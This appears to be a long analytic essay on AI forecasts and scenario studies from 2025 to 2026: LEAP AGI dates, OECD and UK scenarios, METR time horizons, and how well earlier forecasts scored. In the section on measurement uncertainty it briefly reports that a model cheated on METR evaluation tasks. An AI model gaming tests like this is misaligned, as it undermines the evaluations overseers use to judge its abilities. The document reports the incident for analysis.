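In Wave 8 (April and May 2026), the institute asked about AGI itself. Its definition required a commercially available system to beat a 90th-percentile professional at at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance because professionals who use AI will probably get better at their jobs, and AI might keep falling short of a standard that rose with them. The cost condition is fairly loose, since a system that did an accountant's work for four times an accountant's pay would meet it, though few firms would buy it. The requirement to cover "every" occupation is much stricter, since a single occupation that AI does badly could delay the date for all of them.

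The panel decides whether AGI has arrived. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then the year they expected this to happen if it did. This time the institute asked for a probability, which avoided the mistake in the scenario question. But panellists still had to predict their colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. The argument over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 suggests that a majority might not agree until well after a system first meets the conditions.

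The Forecasting Research Institute's summary describes the target in two ways. The main text gives the conditions above, while a footnote gives the target as the first year in which a system on the market does better than the best people at the great majority of non-physical tasks in their jobs. The footnote is stricter in requiring the system to beat the best people rather than the 90th percentile, but looser in requiring most tasks rather than every occupation. It also leaves out the cost condition and uses the date when the system first performs well enough, which could come years before a majority of the panel agrees. The main text is much more detailed and probably closer to what panellists read, but anyone quoting the dates should say which version they are using.

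Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also argues that the institute's short summary of Wave 5 left out important nuance from the full report on how soon AI would overtake the best human forecasters. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in that question because it sells forecasts made by people.

### From a conditional date to an overall one

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date under the same assumption was slightly earlier, at 2047.

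The institute's heading gives the experts' median as 2050 without repeating the assumption, so a reader could easily think that experts consider AGI as likely as not by then. The overall chance is each conditional probability multiplied by 80%.

| By | Chance if a majority agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

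The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises steadily between those years. The seven-year delay after 2050 comes from the 20% chance that no majority will agree this century.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. That date doesn't assume that HLMI will ever arrive, so it should be compared with the panel's 2057 rather than its 2050. The panel's date is about a decade later even though its definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people. The gap doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, because the two surveys asked different experts and Grace's didn't require anyone to agree that the event had happened.

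The date of 2057 is also approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. The table shows three invented experts.

| Expert | Majority agrees before 2100 | If so, by 2050 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, as on the real panel, and multiplying them gives 40%. But the median of the experts' own overall forecasts, in the last column, is 28.5%.

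The shortcut gives the exact median if the experts who think AGI is most likely this century also expect it soonest. If A gave 80% for 2050, B 50% and C 30%, the overall chances would be 76%, 40% and 12%, with a median of exactly 40%. Real experts probably tend to follow this pattern, so 2057 may be close to the correct year. The institute could find out by multiplying each expert's own answers before taking the median.

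The 20% chance by 2039 suggests that most of the panel expects slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, and it is better evidence of this than the scenario question. However, those leaders have usually talked about what AI will be able to do, while the panel forecast when most of its own members would accept that AI had met a strict definition.

### How the same people changed their minds

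Wave 8 also repeated a question that the panel had answered in the first wave, in the summer of 2025. Panellists forecast the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, using a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, for technologies of the century, and agriculture is at level 9, for technologies of the millennium. Level 10 is for events on the scale of the rise of humans.

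Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels from 5 to 10. Their expected level is the average of these levels, weighted by the probabilities they gave. The table covers only people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
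| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 in 2025 to level 8 in 2026.

The same people answered both times, so new members can't explain these changes. That makes the changes better evidence that people changed their minds than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers. But the changes were modest and went in both directions. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. People who had left the panel by 2026 might have changed their minds differently.

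The gap between superforecasters and experts fell by about half, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. In the 2022 tournament, most of the disagreement about AI risk remained after months of argument. In LEAP, superforecasters moved closer to experts without any organised debate, perhaps because of what AI systems achieved in those nine months. But the institute publishes the panel's answers, so members can see them before they answer again. LEAP is therefore a little like a slow Delphi study, and some of the convergence may come from the same pressure to conform.

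The institute regards the impact question as too subjective to resolve, so nobody will score these forecasts. They also reveal little about when AGI will arrive, because a panellist could raise her estimate of AI's impact if she expected companies to adopt it faster, without expecting AGI any sooner. The impact question was the first that the institute repeated, so there is no earlier answer to compare with the AGI date of 2050.

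### Risks and benefits in the summer of 2026

In the next two waves, the institute instead told panellists to assume that either the slow or the rapid scenario had come true by 2030, and asked what would follow. This avoids the confusion over votes, because nobody has to say how likely the scenario is.

Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress was slow, and 10% if it was rapid. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. A world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too, such as in how governments had behaved, so the difference isn't purely an effect of faster AI.

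The same wave included another pair of questions like those on AGI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If it did, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. Together, these figures imply about a 31% chance by 2035, with the same caution about multiplying medians.

Wave 10, in June and July, was about the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress was slow and 95 if it was rapid. In the rapid case, experts expected the economies of rich countries to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. They also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%.

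A growth rate of 5% is high by recent standards but surprisingly low for a world in which AI had matched the best human workers twenty years earlier. One possible reason, given by an expert in one of the first three waves, is that when most of an economy speeds up, the parts that stay slow become more costly bottlenecks, just as a blocked canal does more damage when more ships use it.

### The survey of economists

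The institute also ran a separate survey about the economy. LEAP had asked experts to forecast the number of white-collar jobs in the United States, and the median expert expected 2% growth between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. But LEAP didn't ask how much of the change AI would cause, so experts could have expected slower growth because of AI, a recession or an ageing population.

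From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and researchers from several American universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with very accurate records and 401 members of the public. The survey had about as many economists as LEAP but focused on economic outcomes such as growth, employment and inequality. Participants also forecast growth assuming rapid AI progress.

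Asking for both kinds of forecast helps show what economists disagree about. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 6% a year if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. One gives rapid progress a 50% chance and the other 10%, so their overall forecasts are 4% and 2.4%. These forecasts differ only because the economists disagree about how likely rapid progress is, not about how it would affect growth.

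Now suppose both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it. One thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 10%, and the other thinks it would raise growth only to 3%. Their overall forecasts are 4.4% and 2.3%. The gap is similar, but this time they agree about AI progress and disagree about its effect on the economy. News about a more capable model might bring the first pair closer together, but it would do little for the second pair, who would need evidence of what happens when firms use such a model.

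## Scenario studies by governments and institutes, 2025 to 2026

Many officials plan with scenarios because they can't wait for forecasters to agree on when AGI will arrive. In 2026 the OECD and the British government each published scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely any of them was. The appliedAI Institute, a German nonprofit, gave each of its projections a probability.

### How a foresight team builds scenarios

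A team usually starts with trend analysis, measuring how quickly something has been changing and working out what would follow if the change continued. In horizon scanning, the team looks for early signs of change that the trends don't yet show, such as a training method only a few laboratories have tried. The team then maps the drivers, the forces that could speed up or hold back the trends, and picks out those that are both important and uncertain. Experts check the list and point out what is missing. Hobbs and colleagues used all of these methods for the OECD's scenarios, along with road mapping, which sets out what researchers would have to achieve before a later advance became possible.

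Computing power was one of their drivers. The amount used to train the most advanced models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that this growth could continue until about 2030, when electricity would start to limit it. The largest training run would then use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's did and might need 6 gigawatts of power. At the time of the estimate, all US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts.

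AI's help to its own developers is a much more uncertain driver. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools were about 20% slower, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

Next, the team has to combine the drivers into futures that make sense. Britain's Government Office for Science has explained this step in the most detail. It built its first set of scenarios, which appear in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, with the help of more than 70 experts in 2023. The team chose five uncertainties: what AI could do, who had access to it, how safe it was, how widely people used it and how countries got on. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations.

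The team then checked every pair of outcomes for consistency and discarded combinations that contained a contradictory pair. If the team decided, for example, that extremely capable AI could not coexist with very little use of it, that would rule out eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. In the actual study, thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

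In the office's 2026 edition, AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. The office picks scenarios for their variety, and they are not necessarily equally likely, so this split doesn't mean that it sees a 40% chance of a slowdown.

In the two scenarios where progress continues, AI can do most of the work of someone with a remote job. In one, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in the other, AI displaces a large share of office workers and most of the profits go abroad. An employment ministry can learn more from comparing these two than from comparing two speeds of AI progress. The Government Office for Science leaves new British government action out of every scenario so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes.

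### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD's study, published in February 2026, presents four scenarios for 2030 that differ mainly in how far AI progresses. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Eight worked at universities in Europe, Asia and the Americas, one worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and none came from an AI company. A larger OECD expert group on the future of AI then reviewed the scenarios.

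In the first scenario, progress stalls soon after 2025 because existing methods reach their limits and nobody finds a replacement. Companies still make AI easier to use and put it into more products. In the second, progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined computer tasks that take people hours or days. In the third, progress continues at the recent pace, so AI can complete many longer professional projects under general direction. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches people at most or all cognitive tasks.

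Hobbs and colleagues scored each scenario on the OECD's nine scales of AI ability, where 5 means roughly human level. The first column gives the scores for the best systems of late 2024.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
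| Critical thinking and self-monitoring | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Continual learning accounts for much of the difference between the scenarios. If progress slows, systems get better at recording and retrieving key facts but still struggle to learn new skills after release. If progress continues, developers imitate continual learning fairly well with very long context windows, databases and frequent automatic retraining. Only the accelerating scenario includes a breakthrough that lets systems learn on the job as people do.

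Each scenario also has a historical parallel. The speed of passenger aircraft rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. Discoveries of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easier ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster between 2000 and 2020. These parallels give no reason to expect AI to follow one path rather than another.

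### The extrapolation behind the scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios more concrete by extending METR's measurements of task time horizons, the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate. They assumed that in the stalling scenario the time horizon would double once more and then stop growing. In the slowing scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The doubling time stays the same if progress continues, and each doubling is 10% quicker than the last if progress accelerates. The table shows five of the seven kinds of task they used.

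| Kind of task | Length in 2025 | Doubling time | 2030 if progress stalls | If it slows | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Competition mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 3 hours | 17 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
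| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

(Elsewhere, Hobbs and colleagues give 217 minutes for GPT-5's software tasks. They probably misread 2 hours 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes.)

In these figures, a "day" means 24 hours of work and a "month" means 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which would take someone working 40 hours a week more than four months. The 24 days for software in the continuing scenario therefore equal about 14 working weeks, although the study's summary describes tasks that might take a person a month.

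The accelerating scenario is very sensitive to how much less time each doubling is assumed to take than the one before. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 7, 6.3, 5.67 months and so on. Their total can never exceed 7 ÷ 0.1, or 70 months, so the curve becomes vertical in less than six years. If each doubling takes 30% less time, the limit is about 23 months.

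Hobbs and colleagues call their choice of a 10% speed-up per doubling "relatively arbitrary" and give dates for other values. The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up, in 2034 with 3%, and in 2037 with none. The date therefore varies by ten years depending on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. They also stop the extrapolation at tasks that take one month, because they think task length is a poor measure of AI's ability beyond that point.

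### When some abilities improve faster than others

The four main scenarios assume that AI's abilities keep improving at roughly their present rates relative to one another. Hobbs and colleagues relax this assumption in eight variants, two for each scenario. In one variant of the stalling scenario, AI gets better at solving problems in a few fields, such as mathematics and coding, but still can't carry out a series of tasks to reach a larger goal. In the other, agents get better at checking their progress, so they can carry out simple computer tasks on their own. In one variant of the slowing scenario, robots can cope with changing surroundings, and in the other, AI stays poor at dealing with groups of people.

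"Forgetful AI" is a variant of the continuing scenario in which nobody finds a good substitute for continual learning. Systems become more creative and better at monitoring their own work, but fail at tasks that require retaining new information. The score for knowledge, learning and memory is 3 instead of 4. This weakness also lowers problem solving from 4 to 3 and social interaction from 3 to 2, because both depend on remembering earlier events. In "Digital-Only AI", the cognitive scores stay the same, but vision falls to 3 and both robotics scores fall to 2.

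The last two variants belong to the accelerating scenario. In the AGI variant, every score is 5, including those for robots and handling objects, which is a stricter test than many others. The OECD uses "AGI" only in the name of this variant, but the main accelerating scenario already has human-level scores for the other seven abilities. It would therefore count as AGI under definitions that ignore physical work, such as those of Morris and Legg.

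In the superintelligence variant, AI exceeds human level on every score except the two for robotics, which stay at 5. Systems might do the same intellectual work as people but faster and on a larger scale, or do intellectual work that no person can. Hobbs and colleagues think this would probably require algorithms that use data and computing power far more efficiently.

### Why the OECD gives no probabilities

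Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. They judged the evidence too weak to rule out any scenario or variant, and the experts they interviewed had little confidence in their own predictions. The experts' expectations for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, which for some included a plateau or superintelligence. The interviewers also asked when, if ever, AI would surpass people at most relevant abilities with little or no human input, but they published no dates from the answers, so nobody can compare those answers with the forecasts of AGI panels.

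### Which scenarios have become less plausible

The study uses evidence from before the end of October 2025, and its software figures were soon out of date. In the stalling scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 complete software tasks of about 4 hours. METR had already measured 12 hours by February 2026, when the study came out. By November, the figure was about 40 hours, while the slowing scenario reaches 48 hours only in mid-2030.

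Software progress has exceeded even the fastest scenario. If the task length had started at 137 minutes in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, it would have reached between 11 and 14 hours, depending on whether the speed-up applies to the first doubling.

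Progress was also rapid on OSWorld, the test behind the OECD's figures for computer use. The appliedAI Institute reports that the best score rose from 12% to 73%, slightly above the human score of 72%. So progress did not stall at the 2025 level, at least in software and computer use. It could still plateau later at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that this might happen after rapid progress until 2027.

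The slowing scenario now appears to greatly understate progress in software, but it could still prove right about social skills or robots. The METR results don't confirm the accelerating scenario, because it also requires human-level creativity, judgment and continual learning, and METR's tests of judgment still showed serious weaknesses in 2026.

By June 2026, the British Government Office for Science's scenarios no longer included a stall. Even their lowest capability score means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and in both slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028. The two studies agree about much else, but they aren't independent. Hobbs reviewed or advised on the British scenarios as an outside expert, and both studies describe the robots in their fastest scenario in the same words.

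### Probabilities for the next 36 months

The appliedAI Institute looks only 36 months ahead. It argues that projections beyond that wouldn't help with decisions, because progress in AI, investment, the movement of skilled workers and the reactions of institutions affect each other too much. Its three projections are a plateau (5%), continued progress at the recent pace (50%) and faster progress (45%).

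The institute defines its projections only by the speed of progress, so that exactly one should come closest to what happens and the probabilities can add up to 100%. The British office could not assign probabilities to its scenarios in the same way, because it expects the real future to combine parts of several or to move from one to another. A team that wants to publish probabilities therefore has to plan for them when it writes the scenarios.

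The institute based its percentages on four drivers: new designs and training methods, agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It gave them roughly equal weight and combined them by what it calls "structured judgment", without a formula. The automation of research mattered most for the choice between the two faster projections. Progress accelerates if AI's contributions to AI research build on each other, but continues at a steady pace if human researchers remain the bottleneck.

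The case for 45% relies heavily on statements by the heads of AI companies, who may gain from optimism. The institute also argues against a plateau on the grounds that no major expert predicts stagnation. Some of the OECD's experts thought a plateau was plausible, but an outcome with a 5% chance can still be plausible. The percentages are the institute's own judgment, because its published study had no outside expert panel, though it hopes to set one up.

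The study lists in advance the events that would change its probabilities. A leap in agents' reliability, such as a METR task time horizon of more than 24 hours, would shift probability towards faster progress, while a serious accident caused by AI would shift it towards a plateau. After such an event, staff should review the evidence within two weeks and explain any change of more than five percentage points.

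The appliedAI Institute's latest expert review, on 6 August 2026, left all three percentages unchanged. METR's November result has since passed the 24-hour mark, so a new estimate is due under the institute's rules. Another trigger in its study is several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their code. The institute already reports this about Anthropic and OpenAI on its website. The 45% estimate may have included that evidence from the start, in which case the trigger can't add much.

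The boundary between the two faster projections is also vague. The institute gives some markers, such as annual sales of humanoid robots above 50,000 for continued progress and above 100,000 for faster progress. But it doesn't explain which projection applies if software accelerates and robots don't. This is quite possible, because most humanoid robots still run for only one to four hours on a battery, and batteries improve by only about 5% to 10% a year.

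### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The main objection to scenarios without probabilities is that they can't be used to set priorities. Hobbs and colleagues call everything from a standstill to superintelligence "plausible", a word that could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

The appliedAI Institute uses its probabilities to sort possible measures into three groups. Some, such as a large retraining programme, are worthwhile at any speed of progress. Others, such as preparing for cyberattacks by AI agents, become important if progress continues or accelerates, which the institute considers 95% likely. A third group, including emergency taxes to replace lost income tax, matters mainly if progress accelerates, which the institute considers 45% likely. The institute then weighs these probabilities against how much each measure could achieve.

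The reply is that such numbers look more precise than they are. Nobody can derive 45% from the institute's evidence, and another careful team could reasonably have chosen 30% or 60%. More generally, the Government Office for Science distinguishes risk, for which analysts can calculate probabilities, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data won't settle the matter. It places AI in the second category and therefore advises officials to look for policies that work reasonably well in every scenario.

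This is good advice when such policies exist, but a ministry may be able to afford only one of two measures. Suppose the first would save €10 billion if progress accelerates and nothing otherwise, while the second would save €6 billion if progress either continues or accelerates. Under the institute's probabilities, the expected savings are 0.45 × 10, or €4.5 billion, for the first and 0.95 × 6, or €5.7 billion, for the second, so the ministry should choose the second.

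If the chance of a plateau stays at 5%, the first measure is the better choice only when the chance of acceleration is above 57%. The ministry therefore only needs to judge whether acceleration is clearly less likely than that, not whether its chance is 35% or 45%. If its advisers disagree about that judgment, the choice depends on the forecast, and a single published percentage would have hidden the problem. Used this way, a rough probability is more helpful than none and does little harm if it is somewhat wrong.

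People still weight scenarios that come without probabilities. When the British health department applied the government's five scenarios to health and social care, it used only the three with advanced AI, because it thought the important question for the health service was how to use such AI, not whether it would exist. This may have been a sensible way to limit the work, but it gave no weight to the two slow scenarios, including one in which slower progress still brings serious security problems. A stated probability would have made that choice easier to challenge.

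Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to use forecasts to structure their scenarios. For example, a planner could use the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts to write three scenarios: one in which a majority of the panel agrees by 2039 that AGI exists (about a 20% chance), one in which this happens between 2039 and 2065 (about 40%), and one in which it happens later or never (about 40%). The planner would then add what the forecasts leave out, such as which countries control the technology and how employers use it.

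Any weakness in the forecasts would carry over into the scenarios. A planner who used the 2023 survey of AI researchers would get dates 69 years apart depending on whether the scenarios were about tasks or jobs. It would be safer to test the policy against both sets of dates.

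## How the forecasts have scored and how forecasters revised them, 2025 to 2026

It is too early to score a forecast that puts AGI in 2050, but many of the people who gave such dates also forecast what AI would do within one to four years. Enough time has passed to score a fair number of those short-term forecasts. AI systems have done better than most of them predicted, though the size of the error varies a lot from question to question.

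### Four tests from the 2022 tournament

In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and experts forecast how well AI would do on four tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
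| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Experts' forecasts were more accurate on every test, but they still gave each result less than a 50% chance. The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 2.3% for something that happens scores 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

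Still, the four misses mostly reflect one surprise. All of them depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so a forecaster who didn't expect that would have got all four wrong.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't cautious about technology in general. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

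Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025

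AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom had heard of the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

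| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
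| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sums up the forecasts as about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. "About right" is a little generous, since two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, but one was 7 points too high and the other two were 13 and 20 points too low. People who answered later also had an easier task, because 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard had answered before o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

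Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the old figure accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because respondents underestimated growth, which was about 4.8 times in a year.

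Respondents did worse on risk than the benchmark results might suggest. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The score covers only three questions, and all three depended on OpenAI's own decisions, so respondents were partly forecasting how the company would behave.

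### Two forecasts by the standing panel

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made a more serious mistake about programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

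The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together had solved three different problems, which made the advance look smaller. A score of 5 out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. But a higher score soon made this objection much weaker. Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight problems.

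The panel's forecast of task time horizons was out of date before the survey closed. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

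METR's latest headline figure, from November, is about a working week (40 hours) at 50% success. In August 2025, GPT-5 managed tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success but only 25 minutes with 80% success. If that ratio has held, 40 hours at 50% corresponds to about 7 hours at 80%. Applying the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports to the May result gives a second estimate for 80% success, nearly 11 hours by 20 November. Both estimates are rough, but even the lower one is twice what the experts expected for the end of the year.

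The panel's longer forecast on the same scale also looks too slow. On these estimates, AI either can already complete 8-hour tasks with 80% success or will do so within a few weeks. Experts gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, superforecasters by 2028, and the public by 2037.

Forecasters who follow METR's work closely made smaller errors of the same kind. When Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, the best model could complete five-hour tasks half the time. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued. By March she thought her forecast was much too low. She had given only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours, and the November figure is close to that.

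### When the measure itself becomes uncertain

Some of the apparent error in these forecasts may come from the measurements. METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for the model that made Cotra change her mind, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. Only five of the 228 tasks took people that long.

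Cheating by AI models also made forecasts harder to score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its task time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A forecast of 24 hours could have been far too high or far too low, depending on a scoring rule that nobody had specified in advance.

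The November update used a new set with much longer tasks, which should help. But Kinniment and colleagues say in its title that AI's abilities are "getting harder to measure", and this will affect anyone who tries to score forecasts for 2027.

The speed-up since 2025 does not seem to be caused by the scale itself, though. Fithian found that extra length adds little difficulty for tasks of up to about 30 minutes. The best models had passed that point by the start of 2025, so the recent doublings have come on the part of the scale where extra length adds more difficulty.

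### The researchers' task milestones

The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues is harder to score, because nobody is responsible for deciding when AI can do a task. In 2023, respondents expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that takes payments and to fine-tune a language model without help. Systems that complete week-long software projects can very probably do both already. Other forecasts are still unresolved. Respondents expected AI to take more than ten years to write a machine learning paper good enough for a leading conference, and in a 2026 experiment reviewers still rejected both papers written by AI agents.

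The clearest miss concerns mathematics. In 2023 the researchers also expected AI to need more than ten years to solve a famous open problem. The 2024 edition, which AI Impacts put online in September 2026, repeated the question. More than 1,000 researchers answered the survey in December 2024. Their median forecast was about 2054 for solving a problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date, although formally validating the result could take several years.

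LEAP's experts were less wrong. Their median forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, was 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues give 60% by 2040. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone does not prove the panel badly calibrated, though a median of 2054 is harder to defend.

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

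Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks forecasters would have done pretty well by assuming that what leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

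Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. Todd says he went wrong partly because he expected progress to fall back halfway towards its older, slower trend. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advances in mathematics. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

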